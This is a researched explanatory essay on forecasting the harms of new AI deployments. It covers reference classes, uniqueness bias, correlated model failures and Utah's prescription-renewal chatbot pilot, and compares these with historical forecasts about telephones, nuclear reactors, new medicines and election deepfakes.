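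### Using several classes

The remaining option is to keep several classes and publish a forecast from each. *Multitudinous outside views* supports this indirectly by questioning whether any one outside view is "the" outside view, since any choice of class depends on some idea of similarity. If the officials publish all the forecasts, readers can see how much the results depend on the idea of similarity used.

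Averaging the forecasts hides this and requires choosing a type of average. If the telephone triage forecast is based on real patients, the four classes give 5, 17, 30 and 84 harms. Their ordinary average is 34, while their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is about 22. The ordinary average is the expected number of harms if each class is equally likely to be the right guide, so it suits a budget for compensation. However, most of it comes from the highest forecast, which is one of the least reliable.

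Evidence that using several classes improves accuracy is thin. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four language models from 2024 the same 100 forecasting questions with 38 different prompts. Asking the models to consider several reference classes improved their Brier scores by 0.004, from a typical score of a little over 0.2. Asking them to start from a base rate improved the scores by 0.011. Neither gain was statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts. The prompts contained no data, so the models had to recall or guess the base rates. Officials with actual records might gain more, but simply being told to think of more classes is unlikely to improve accuracy much.

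The better reason to use several classes is that officials can see from the spread whether the choice of class matters. The spread is not a confidence interval, because all four classes could be wrong in the same direction. But if the service would release the assistant even at 84 harms, because delays in seeing a doctor hurt more people than that, the officials don't need to settle the dispute between the maker and the patients' group. If it would release at 17 and refuse at 84, they need to find out whether their patients, with this assistant, miss emergencies about as often as callers to a nurse line or as often as the people in the chatbot study.

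## How much does novelty weaken the forecast?

The assistant's maker could argue that none of the four reference classes applies because nothing like the assistant has ever existed. Project managers often say this about their own projects, and they are usually wrong.

### Uniqueness bias

Uniqueness bias is the tendency of planners to see their own projects as more unusual than they are. The Project Management Institute, the profession's largest body, encourages this bias by defining a project as something that creates a "unique product, service, or result". Some managers also exaggerate their project's novelty on purpose, because novel projects attract money more easily than copies.

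Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, were the first to compare perceived uniqueness with project outcomes. They asked the leaders of 219 finished IT projects, which cost between $77,000 and $4.5 billion, to rate from one to ten how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point was associated with about 5 percentage points more cost overrun (margin of error 1 to 9). The fitted line runs from about 6% under budget at a rating of one to about 38% over at a rating of ten. Flyvbjerg and colleagues put the risk of an extreme overrun, 76% or more, at 1% for the lowest rating and 37% for the highest, although their published coefficients imply nearer 30% for the highest. Ratings had no clear connection with delays.

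They then checked whether the 59 projects rated seven or higher were really unique, and for each one found a similar earlier or simultaneous project in the same organisation or industry. In five of the 59, a bank was complying with a regulation that every other bank in its jurisdiction was implementing. One manager gave a ten to installing a standard warehouse package in the Czech Republic, though the company had already installed it for clients in nearly 1,000 other places.

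Flyvbjerg and colleagues conclude that truly unique projects hardly exist. The leaders of the Apollo programme objected when people called it exceptional, because earlier American and Soviet flights had supplied most of the knowledge it needed. At one conference, an executive proposed text messaging as a unique project because nobody had foreseen how fast it would grow. Others replied that the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine were precedents, and that their histories would have suggested a slow start followed by rapid growth.

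Flyvbjerg admits he made the mistake himself. In 2004 a Swedish official asked him what it would cost to dismantle the country's nuclear power stations, and he replied that he couldn't help because hardly anyone had done it. The official had noticed that consultants put the risk of a cost overrun below the recorded risk for roads and railways, which made no sense for a job that would take decades and that almost nobody had tried. The official proposed using the transport figures as a minimum and raising them as experience accumulated, and Sweden adopted the idea.

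In *The Uniqueness Trap*, a version for managers, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues advise splitting a project with no obvious precedent into parts that have one. A project leader at an international bank told them that its big computing programmes looked unique until the teams broke them into tasks. Other teams had already moved data between systems and knew how long it took to set up a test environment.

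### What the study leaves open

The managers gave their ratings after their projects had ended. Someone whose project has just cost twice its budget has good reason to remember it as unique, so the overrun may have caused the rating. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concede in the working paper that they cannot rule this out statistically, but in the version for managers they call the bias the cause of the overruns. Their main defence is that high ratings were also associated with unknowns in the design and shifting requirements, which would have existed before the overrun. But those descriptions came from the same interviews, so hindsight could have affected them too.

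High uniqueness ratings may also have reflected real difficulty. Projects with many unknowns are harder, and in one of the paper's models these unknowns added to the risk of an extreme overrun even after allowing for perceived uniqueness. If the ratings did reflect difficulty, a forecaster who applies the average overrun to every project will set the budget too low for projects that managers call unique, even though those projects have precedents.

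The study also can't show how well a reference class works for something really new, because it included no such projects. Most of the projects with the highest ratings replaced old computer systems. A project counted as having a precedent if another had a similar scope, and by that standard any symptom checker is a precedent for the assistant. The study measured cost overruns, which Kahneman and Tversky thought were fairly easy to compare across technologies, and nobody has shown the same for harm rates.

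The Swedish floor has a similar limit. It worked because the official had good reason to think dismantling reactors was riskier than building roads. The health officials don't know whether the assistant is more or less dangerous than a nurse line, so they can't tell whether the nurses' rate is a floor or a ceiling.

### Four ways a deployment can be new

Precedents exist for almost everything, but a deployment can still differ from them in ways that make part of the forecast unreliable. In January 2026, for example, Utah waived some of its rules so that a chatbot from the company Doctronic could renew prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medicines and medical history, and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then either sends the renewal to a local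 pharmacy or passes the patient to a doctor. For now, doctors review every renewal first, but the plan is to end that review.

**New abilities in many hands** can cause harms that the reference class doesn't cover. Records of photo-editing software contain few deepfakes made by people with no editing skill, so they would not have helped anyone predict the non-consensual images that Grok produced. When a harm is missing from a class because nobody could yet cause it, its recorded rate of zero is no evidence that it will be rare. Exposure is also hard to forecast, because nobody knows how many people will use an ability they have never had. The inventors of texting might have predicted the shape of its growth from the history of the telephone, but not how many messages people would send. Doctronic is not very new in this respect, since patients could already get renewals.

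If a new tool acts without a person in the loop, a harm rate from tools whose advice nurses checked will be too low. That rate is the rate of harmful errors multiplied by the share the nurses missed. If nurses catch four in five harmful errors, a recorded rate of 3 per million uses becomes 15 per million without them, and the health service's forecast rises from 30 harms to 150.

In the first five months of Utah's pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information on the other 9%, which went to a second doctor. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. Without their review, pharmacies would have received between two and six renewals per 100 requests that a doctor would have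 held back.

Few of these disagreements would have injured anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that those rated so far carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

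*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports three more pilots that could end in care without human review. A draft Utah bill from November 2026 separates systems that act only after a clinician decides, systems that act first under a written protocol, and systems that treat patients with no meaningful review (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). A forecaster could sort past cases into the same categories to avoid applying a harm rate from supervised tools to an unsupervised one.

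When one model serves many users, it can repeat the same error across them, so the cases are no longer independent. If 1,000 nurses each answer 10,000 calls, each nurse might have a 1% chance of holding some dangerous misconception, such as that a certain kind of chest pain is always indigestion. Suppose a nurse who holds it seriously harms three patients on average in 10,000 calls. About ten nurses will hold it, and together they will cause about 30 harms, give or take 11. If one model answers all 10 million calls, with the same 1% chance of the same misconception, the expected number of harms is still 30, but there is a 99% chance of no harms and a 1% chance of about 3,000.

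This is correlated failure, and it makes a long record much less informative than it looks. If 20 earlier models each had a 1% chance of such a fault, there is an 82% chance that none of them had it, however many millions of calls they answered. For this kind of fault, each model counts as only one independent case, so 20 clean records can't rule out a chance as high as 14% that the next model has one.

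A shared fault has the advantage that a single correction removes it everywhere, whereas ten nurses have to be found before they can be retrained. If someone notices and corrects the model's misconception after the first month of a five-year deployment, about 50 patients are harmed instead of 3,000.

If a system changes after release, its earlier harm rate and exposure no longer hold. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more prescription renewals. The AI referred 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. If the company eliminated the overcautious referrals, the AI would renew about 81 requests in 100 instead of 72, and the extra nine would be cases it had flagged as doubtful. The company also wants to add medicines to its list of about 190, possibly including injections,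 which it had left out for safety.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, calls this kind of expansion "scope creep." She worries that vendors may make big changes to a tool with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Changes can also make a system safer. Utah has already had one drug removed from the list, and OpenAI's newer models gave fewer bad replies about self-harm than its older ones. In either case, a harm rate recorded last year may not apply to the current system.

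### The arithmetic of doubt

A forecaster who suspects that a class doesn't fit can put a number on the suspicion. Suppose that 1% of similar deployments caused a serious incident in their first year. The forecaster is 80% sure that this class applies to the new system, and would put the chance at 20% if it does not. The forecast is then

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20% = 0.8% + 4% = 4.8%.

Five sixths of the answer comes from the doubt, so better records of the past cases would hardly change it, as the first change in the table shows.

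| Change to the example | Forecast |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.8% |
| The class rate is 2%, not 1% | 5.6% |
| The forecaster is 90% sure that the class applies | 2.9% |
| The chance is 10%, not 20%, if the class does not apply | 2.8% |

Given these doubts, any class rate below 5% accounts for less than half of the forecast. Road planners rarely face this problem because they are nearly certain that a new road belongs in the same class as past roads, and overruns are common.

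Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the same reasoning on scientific estimates of rare disasters. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the chance that matters is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand, then P(X) is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals, and a study that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample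 from two leading journals.

When doubts are that small, the correction matters only if the original estimate is tiny. It would turn a 10% risk into about 10.001%. A forecaster who applies old records to a new kind of AI has doubts of perhaps 20%, so the correction matters for ordinary risks too.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. A reference class forecast can fail in similar ways: the past may be no guide to this kind of case, the forecaster may have picked the wrong class, or someone may have miscounted the harms or the uses. All three have to be right, so their probabilities multiply. A forecaster who is 95% sure that the past is a guide, 88% sure of the class and 96% sure of the counts can be only about 80% sure of the whole forecast.

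Doubt can also lower the estimate when the class rate is high. If 30% of past deployments had caused an incident, the same doubts would give 28%. But serious harms are usually rare in the records, so the true chance has more room to be above the recorded rate than below it.

Ord and colleagues say that a second, independent argument reduces doubt, in reply to the objection that no amount of evidence would help because doubt never disappears completely. Suppose symptom checkers and nurse lines both gave a forecast of 1%, and each had a 20% chance of being the wrong reference class. If those chances were independent, both classes would be wrong only 4% of the time, and the forecast would fall to about 1.8%. They probably aren't independent. If the assistant behaves differently because it runs on a language model, it differs from both nurses and old symptom checkers, so the second class adds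 little evidence.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 20% chance of an incident if the class does not apply. No records support it, and it strongly affects the result. Two forecasters with the same records and the same 20% doubt that the class applies would get 1.8% and 10.8% if they set this fallback chance at 5% and 50%. A forecaster can take the fallback from a wider class, such as all software that gives advice to the public, which is a cruder form of weighting cases by similarity. But forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI improves, so it would be unwise to assume that an unfamiliar system will behave like an average one.

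### Splitting a prescription renewal

Forecasters can split a case into parts and limit their doubt to the parts that warrant it. Doctronic's pilot suits this approach because Utah has described the AI's job in detail. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the AI may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start new ones, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

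The rates in the table are invented. For the decision to renew, the forecaster is 80% sure that the precedent applies. The forecaster expects 5 harms per million if it applies and 100 per million if it doesn't.

| Part of the job | Closest precedent | Serious harms per million renewals (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming who the patient is | Online pharmacies | 1 |
| Finding the existing prescription | Pharmacists using the same database | 1 |
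| Checking for drug interactions | Warnings in prescribing software | 4 |
| Asking about side effects and new illnesses | Telephone and online consultations | 6 |
| Deciding to renew with no doctor's review | Nurses and pharmacists who renew under written rules | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24 |
| Total | | 36 |

Two thirds of the forecast harm comes from the one part with a poor precedent. If the state could show that the AI decides much as a nurse with written rules does, reducing the doubt from 20% to 5%, the total would drop from 36 to about 22. Better data on pharmacy databases could lower the total by at most 1. The table leaves out correlated failure because it changes the spread of outcomes more than the average, and because no nurse has ever handled every renewal in a state, so there is no precedent for it.

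The parts of the pilot that look familiar may be less so. The American College of Physicians, which wrote to the state's medical board about the pilot, argues that renewals are often more complex than they first appear, because a doctor reviewing a refill request may notice that the patient is getting worse. If so, the consultations in the fourth row are a poor precedent for a chatbot's questions, and that row needs its own margin for uncertainty.

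Adding up parts also loses some of the benefit of the outside view. Like the textbook team's schedule, a table of parts leaves out whatever nobody thought to list, including harms from how the parts interact, such as patients learning which answers get a renewal. Outside testers who tried to make Doctronic's system misbehave found potential vulnerabilities, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, though the office thinks the guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely. A forecaster could guard against omissions by also forecasting from whole systems, such as telehealth services that renew prescriptions, and examining why the two totals differ.

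There is no record yet of the AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, the part of the pilot with the poorest precedent. In the first phase, which was still under way in August 2026, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. The state's report that nobody has told it of a serious safety incident therefore covers only renewals that doctors had approved. Direct evidence can come only from the second phase, when the AI's renewals go out first and doctors check them afterwards. Healthesystems says that doctors will review every decision in that phase, which covers 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare says that the company will check 10%. Even if all 1,000 patients renewed once and came to no harm, the rule for clean pilots would still allow a harm rate of up to 3,000 per million, which is 30 times the pessimistic figure in the table.

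## How well were the harms of earlier technologies predicted?

Until Utah has a record of unsupervised renewals, forecasters can look at older technologies that were once just as new and compare what people expected with what happened.

Researchers have scored hundreds of old forecasts about whether and when a technology would arrive, but far fewer about its effects on society, including harms.

### Whether and when

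In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reported that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, so Kahn and Wiener were overconfident on any ordinary reading of "very likely".

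The accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts varied greatly by field. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% of those in computing and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50%. He attributes this to trends already visible in 1967. Computer parts were improving steadily, so Kahn and Wiener could extrapolate, whereas in most other fields they had to guess at breakthroughs.

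Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of old forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly mattered. Quantitative methods produced the most accurate forecasts, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, even if on the wrong date. Expert judgment therefore seems best for predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods for predicting when. Forecasts were too early about as often as too late, so a standard uplift, like the one road planners add to cost estimates, would not correct the dates.

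Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, then looked only at forecasts made ten or more years ahead in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). The forecasts came from 16 reports on subjects from space technology to population. Mullins counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon before or after the predicted date, so an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 forecasts that Mullins could check, 152 (35%) succeeded.

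| Method | Forecasts checked | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend in numerical data | 80 | 48% |
| Extending a trend by judgment | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% |

The table leaves out 15 forecasts made by other methods. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better. However, the statistical test could only show that a method was worse than guessing, so passing it does not show that a method was better. On the published counts, the first four methods in the table beat 21% by more than chance would explain, but expert opinion did not. Almost all the expert forecasts come from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report, so their low score may reflect that report more than experts in general.

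Mullins also found, contrary to the earlier study, that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded as often as forecasts for ten years ahead. This is probably partly because the scoring rule allows a ten-year forecast to be off by three years and a 30-year forecast to be off by nine.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which commissioned Mullins's study, wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of more than ten years, but concluded that the old ones could teach him little. Many were too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how often they had to be right. Another was for "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or the ordinary vaccines that already existed.

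Even precise forecasts rarely came with a probability, so nobody can check their calibration. Most had no simple forecast to compare them with, such as an extension of the existing trend, and Muehlhauser does not find Mullins's 21% baseline a convincing substitute. The forecasters also had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check the results. Muehlhauser was less critical of Albright's scoring of Kahn and Wiener's list, and Open Philanthropy saw little value in repeating it.

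The forecasts that can be checked despite these problems are a biased sample. Mullins could check only 435 of 761, and the easiest to check were about things that government agencies count, such as population. These sometimes include harmful side effects. A 1972 forecast, for example, put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level reached 380 in about 2005, well within Mullins's margin of error for a 28-year forecast. The forecasters were projecting a single, smoothly rising quantity that scientists had measured continuously since 1958, and few social harms have a record like that.

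### What the telephone would do

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is one of the few studies to score predictions about the effects of technology separately from predictions about the technology itself. Wise compared predictions made by Americans in those years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were "in the process of fulfilment". Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology. Experts did little better than anyone else, and knowledge of the particular subject did not help at all. The true record may be worse, because it was generous to count predictions still in the process of fulfilment as successes.

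The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool studied one technology in more depth. According to Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, he collected 186 predictions about the telephone covering 65 years. Elon University summarises the effects that people expected, as Pool recorded them in his 1983 book, and they fall roughly into three groups:

- **Mostly right.** People expected the telephone to help doctors, police and fire crews, to become a tool for journalists, to create new jobs, to reduce the art of letter-writing and to let people move out of cities.
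- **Wrong.** The telephone did not bring world peace. In the 1890s John Carty, an engineer who later ran AT&T's engineering, expected a world telephone system to require a common language and to join all peoples in "one brotherhood".
- **Right in both directions.** Some people expected it to help criminals and others expected it to help the police, and it did both.

The grouping depends on hindsight, and the first group is less impressive than it looks. Cars and cheap land also drew people out of cities, so a forecaster who expected the telephone to move people to the suburbs could have been right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. Pool and his students found that the telephone helped families leave for the suburbs but also helped offices concentrate in skyscrapers.

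Pool found that the people who wrongly expected the telephone to defeat crime were journalists and reformers, not the police or the engineers who built the system. He concluded that the best forecasters considered the technology and its market together. Alexander Graham Bell did this in an 1878 letter to the organisers of a London telephone company. Most telephones then connected two fixed points, such as a factory and its owner's house. Bell described wires running from homes, shops and offices to a central exchange that could connect any two of them, and predicted that wires would later link cities. He was trying to attract investors, so he had to think about what customers would pay for.

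Pool's rule is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. William Preece, chief engineer of the British Post Office, also considered the market when he said in 1878 that America needed telephones more than Britain did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. That was sensible at the wages of the day, but he did not allow for changes in wages or telephones. Bell's successful prediction was also about how people would use the telephone, not how that use would affect them.

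The concerns about telephone privacy in Pool's collection come closest to a forecast of harm. People worried about eavesdroppers, with good reason, since several families often shared a line and operators could listen in. Shared lines later disappeared, but wiretapping and unwanted sales calls replaced them as threats to privacy. The early critics correctly predicted the kind of harm but not most of the ways it would happen, and none of them said how many people it would affect.

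Book and Frontani repeated Pool's exercise for the internet, using 244 predictions that newspapers, magazines and one popular book published between 1993 and 1995. They did not score the predictions as right or wrong, because most were impossible to measure. One engineer, for example, predicted that by 2015 "violent conflicts between virtual and actual communities" would be a permanent part of life. That forecast has a date, but judges would probably disagree about whether it came true.

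Predictions of the number of internet users could be checked. Nicholas Negroponte of MIT guessed a billion by 2000, and Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, guessed 300 million. The actual number was about 400 million. In the terms used for the health service's assistant, these were forecasts of exposure, and Cerf's was good. But nobody offered a harm rate to multiply the forecast by, and nobody could have looked one up, because the effect per user of the telegraph, the telephone or television on privacy or community had never been measured.

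### Warnings that people ignored

Wrong predictions of world peace do little damage, so warnings of physical harm matter more. The European Environment Agency's two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013) collect many such warnings that governments ignored.

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that sharp, glass-like asbestos dust was injuring workers, but Britain did not ban the last common uses of asbestos until 1999. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning from leaded petrol would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. The United States finished removing lead from petrol for cars in 1996.

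A base rate would have supported the warnings about both asbestos and leaded gasoline. Doctors in 1898 already knew that mineral dust damaged the lungs of miners and metal grinders, so an official could have expected asbestos dust to do the same. Lead had poisoned painters and factory workers for centuries. But drivers and children took in much less lead than painters did, and nobody then knew what small doses would do over many years. The records of lead workers would have shown that leaded gasoline was dangerous, but not how dangerous.

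Asbestos deaths could be forecast numerically only after thousands of people had died. In 1995 the epidemiologist Julian Peto and colleagues forecast British deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer caused almost entirely by asbestos. They assumed that death rates would rise with age in the same pattern for every generation of men, and scaled that pattern to the deaths already seen in each generation. They expected male deaths to peak at 2,700 to 3,300 a year in about 2020, but the actual figure was about 2,100.

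That forecast was too high by roughly 30% to 60%, but this error is small compared with the factor of 17 that separated the reference classes for the health service's assistant. Peto and colleagues could apply the outside view to harm because the disease is easy to identify, doctors record it on death certificates, and most of the exposure was already over.

### Alarms that proved false

The agency's first volume contained only warnings that proved right. Its editors asked industry for examples of governments acting on a false alarm, but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner searched for such cases for the second volume. Their paper, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reports 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms, mostly in a few books and articles by critics of regulation.

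Hansen and Tickner counted one of the 88 cases as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with at least 67% confidence, that the feared risk did not exist. Four cases qualified: the 1976 American campaign against swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, and Southern leaf corn blight, a maize disease. They judged about a third of the 88 to be real risks. Critics had dismissed acid rain, for example, but a US government assessment found that it had damaged high mountain forests. In another third, including the possible link between mobile phones and brain tumours, the evidence was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or the measure against one risk had created another.

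Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few and the fear of them is misplaced. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox had already objected to the same count when it first appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2007. He argued that it treated doubtful risks as real. Regulators often assume the worst when they set limits, and Cox said the count treated some of these cautious assumptions as facts and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. He pointed out that such a loose test would find few false alarms even if there were many.

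The share of alarms that were false depends heavily on the unsettled cases. Of the cases that Hansen and Tickner consider settled, about 29 alarms were real and four were false, a false-alarm rate of 12%. If every unsettled case proved false, the rate would be 33 out of 62, or 53%. Later evidence has suggested that some of them were false alarms. For example, a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain tumours.

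Regulators and forecasters also need different counts of false warnings. Hansen and Tickner leave out the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which began with a 1998 study of 12 children, because no regulator restricted the vaccine. That makes sense for judging regulators, but a forecaster estimating how often warnings of harm are right should count the claim as a wrong one.

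Neither collection shows how often warnings prove right, because the agency's editors picked warnings that had proved right and the critics picked alarms they believed had proved wrong. The agency's case studies certainly make warnings look more reliable than they are, and the critics' list probably makes them look less reliable. To get a base rate, a researcher would have to list every published warning from some past year, including the forgotten ones, and trace what happened to each.

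The swine flu campaign shows how useful such a list might have been. In early 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. Officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused a paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in roughly one in 100,000 recipients.

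The officials were in effect using a reference class with one member, chosen because it was the worst. Including all the new strains that had infected a few people and then died out would have lowered the forecast, but no list of them existed because small outbreaks usually went unnoticed. The harm from the vaccine was hard to foresee because it was so rare that a trial of several thousand people would almost certainly have had no cases.

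### Reactor accidents

Engineers estimated the probability of one new harm, the meltdown of a nuclear reactor's core, before it happened. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the estimate in 1975 in the *Reactor Safety Study*. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT listed the sequences of failures that could lead to a meltdown, estimated how often each valve, pump and operator would fail, and combined the results. This is a careful version of the inside view. The team estimated one meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation.

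In 1978 a review panel concluded that the 1975 Reactor Safety Study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimate of the risk of nuclear accidents. The panel could not say whether the estimate was too high or too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

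By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and meltdowns had occurred at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the true rate were one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number by then would be about 0.7, and there would be only about a 4% chance of three or more. The observed rate was one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, or one per 2,900 counting Fukushima's three melted reactors separately.

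The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, who had studied two American reactors. Chernobyl had a very different design, and a tsunami caused the Fukushima accident. By 2011, American reactors had had one meltdown in about 3,500 reactor-years. At the calculated rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about one in six, so the American record alone does not refute the estimate. Worldwide experience suggests that the estimate was several times too low for reactors in general.

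The study was better at identifying causes. Engineers had worried most about the sudden break of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk. The accident at Three Mile Island began with a small leak through a stuck valve, and the operators made it worse by reducing the emergency cooling.

A base rate would not have been more accurate in 1975. American power plants had run for only a few hundred reactor-years, and their only meltdown was a partial one in 1966 at Fermi 1, a prototype near Detroit. That implied a rate of one meltdown every few hundred reactor-years, which overestimated the risk by more than the calculation underestimated it. Until there were thousands of reactor-years of experience, the best forecast would have been a rate between the two, with a very wide range around it.

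### New medicines

Medicines are the closest precedent for the health service's question. Each is new, regulators approve it after limited testing, and millions of people may then use it. The full list of approved medicines is public, so nobody has to rely on the cases that made the news.

In a 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new "boxed" warnings (the agency's strongest) and public safety announcements made after approval. They found 123 such actions, affecting 71 of the medicines (32%). Only three medicines were withdrawn.

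Among the affected medicines, the first action typically came 4.2 years after approval, and for three quarters of them it came after more than two and a half years. A forecaster who judged these medicines by their first two years would have thought most of them much safer than they proved to be.

The share depends on what counts as a problem. In 2002, also in *JAMA*, Karen Lasser and colleagues examined 548 medicines approved between 1975 and 1999 and found that 10% had received a boxed warning or been withdrawn. Their figure is lower partly because they did not count safety announcements and partly because some of the medicines had been on sale for only about a year.

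Downing and colleagues found that later safety action was more common among medicines that the agency had approved early on preliminary evidence, those it had approved close to its deadline, psychiatric medicines, and biological medicines, which are made by living cells. The finding on preliminary evidence suggests that it is reasonable to match past cases on the amount of testing before release. It is only suggestive, because early approval usually goes to medicines for serious diseases. Those medicines may be riskier anyway, and doctors may watch them more closely.

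Before seeing any details, regulators should use this base rate to put the chance of serious safety action on the next new medicine at roughly one in three over ten years, and plan to keep watching it well beyond the second year. A company whose trial has just found no serious safety problems is likely to guess much lower. Regulators would still not know how many patients would be injured, because a boxed warning can follow a handful of deaths or thousands, and each warning prevents some later harm.

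If the health service used the figure for its assistant, it would be assuming that someone looks for problems as hard as drug regulators do. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to the agency, which can order further studies. Without a similar system, the assistant might go ten years with no recorded safety problem even if it had harmed many patients. The chemical in a tablet also stays the same after approval, whereas the assistant's maker could replace the underlying model every few months, and each new model might need its own one-in-three estimate.

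## How well have the harms of AI been predicted so far?

Nobody keeps a full list of warnings about AI the way regulators keep a list of new medicines. The famous warnings are probably more dramatic than average and so more likely to prove wrong. Several are old enough to compare with what had happened by late 2026, and with what a base rate would have suggested when they appeared.

### The 2024 elections

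Nearly half the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, and many people expected generative AI, which makes text, images and audio on request, to distort the results. One prediction was of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". Later, in January 2024, the World Economic Forum called false information the most severe short-term global risk and said AI was amplifying it.

By contrast, a forecaster who used the base rate for campaign messages would have expected AI content to change very few votes. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviews the earlier evidence on attempts to sway voters. In 2017 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on advertising and canvassing in American elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They ran nine more experiments, and the average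 effect was again zero. In a later study, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only a small effect on turnout.

That forecast was closer to what happened. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of the Knight First Amendment Institute's study, covers all 78 uses of AI that WIRED recorded in the 2024 elections worldwide. Half of them had no deceptive purpose. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that somebody could have made similar material without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. "Cheap fakes", such as a video of Kamala Harris slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words, were seven times as common in the American election as AI fakes.

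For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. Fact-checkers and journalists had expected many fake videos attacking candidates but saw few. Indian political consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, because hiding it could bring legal trouble or damage their reputations. Propagandists did use AI to reword one message many times so that it looked like the opinion of many people, but the fear of deepfakes had drawn attention away from this.

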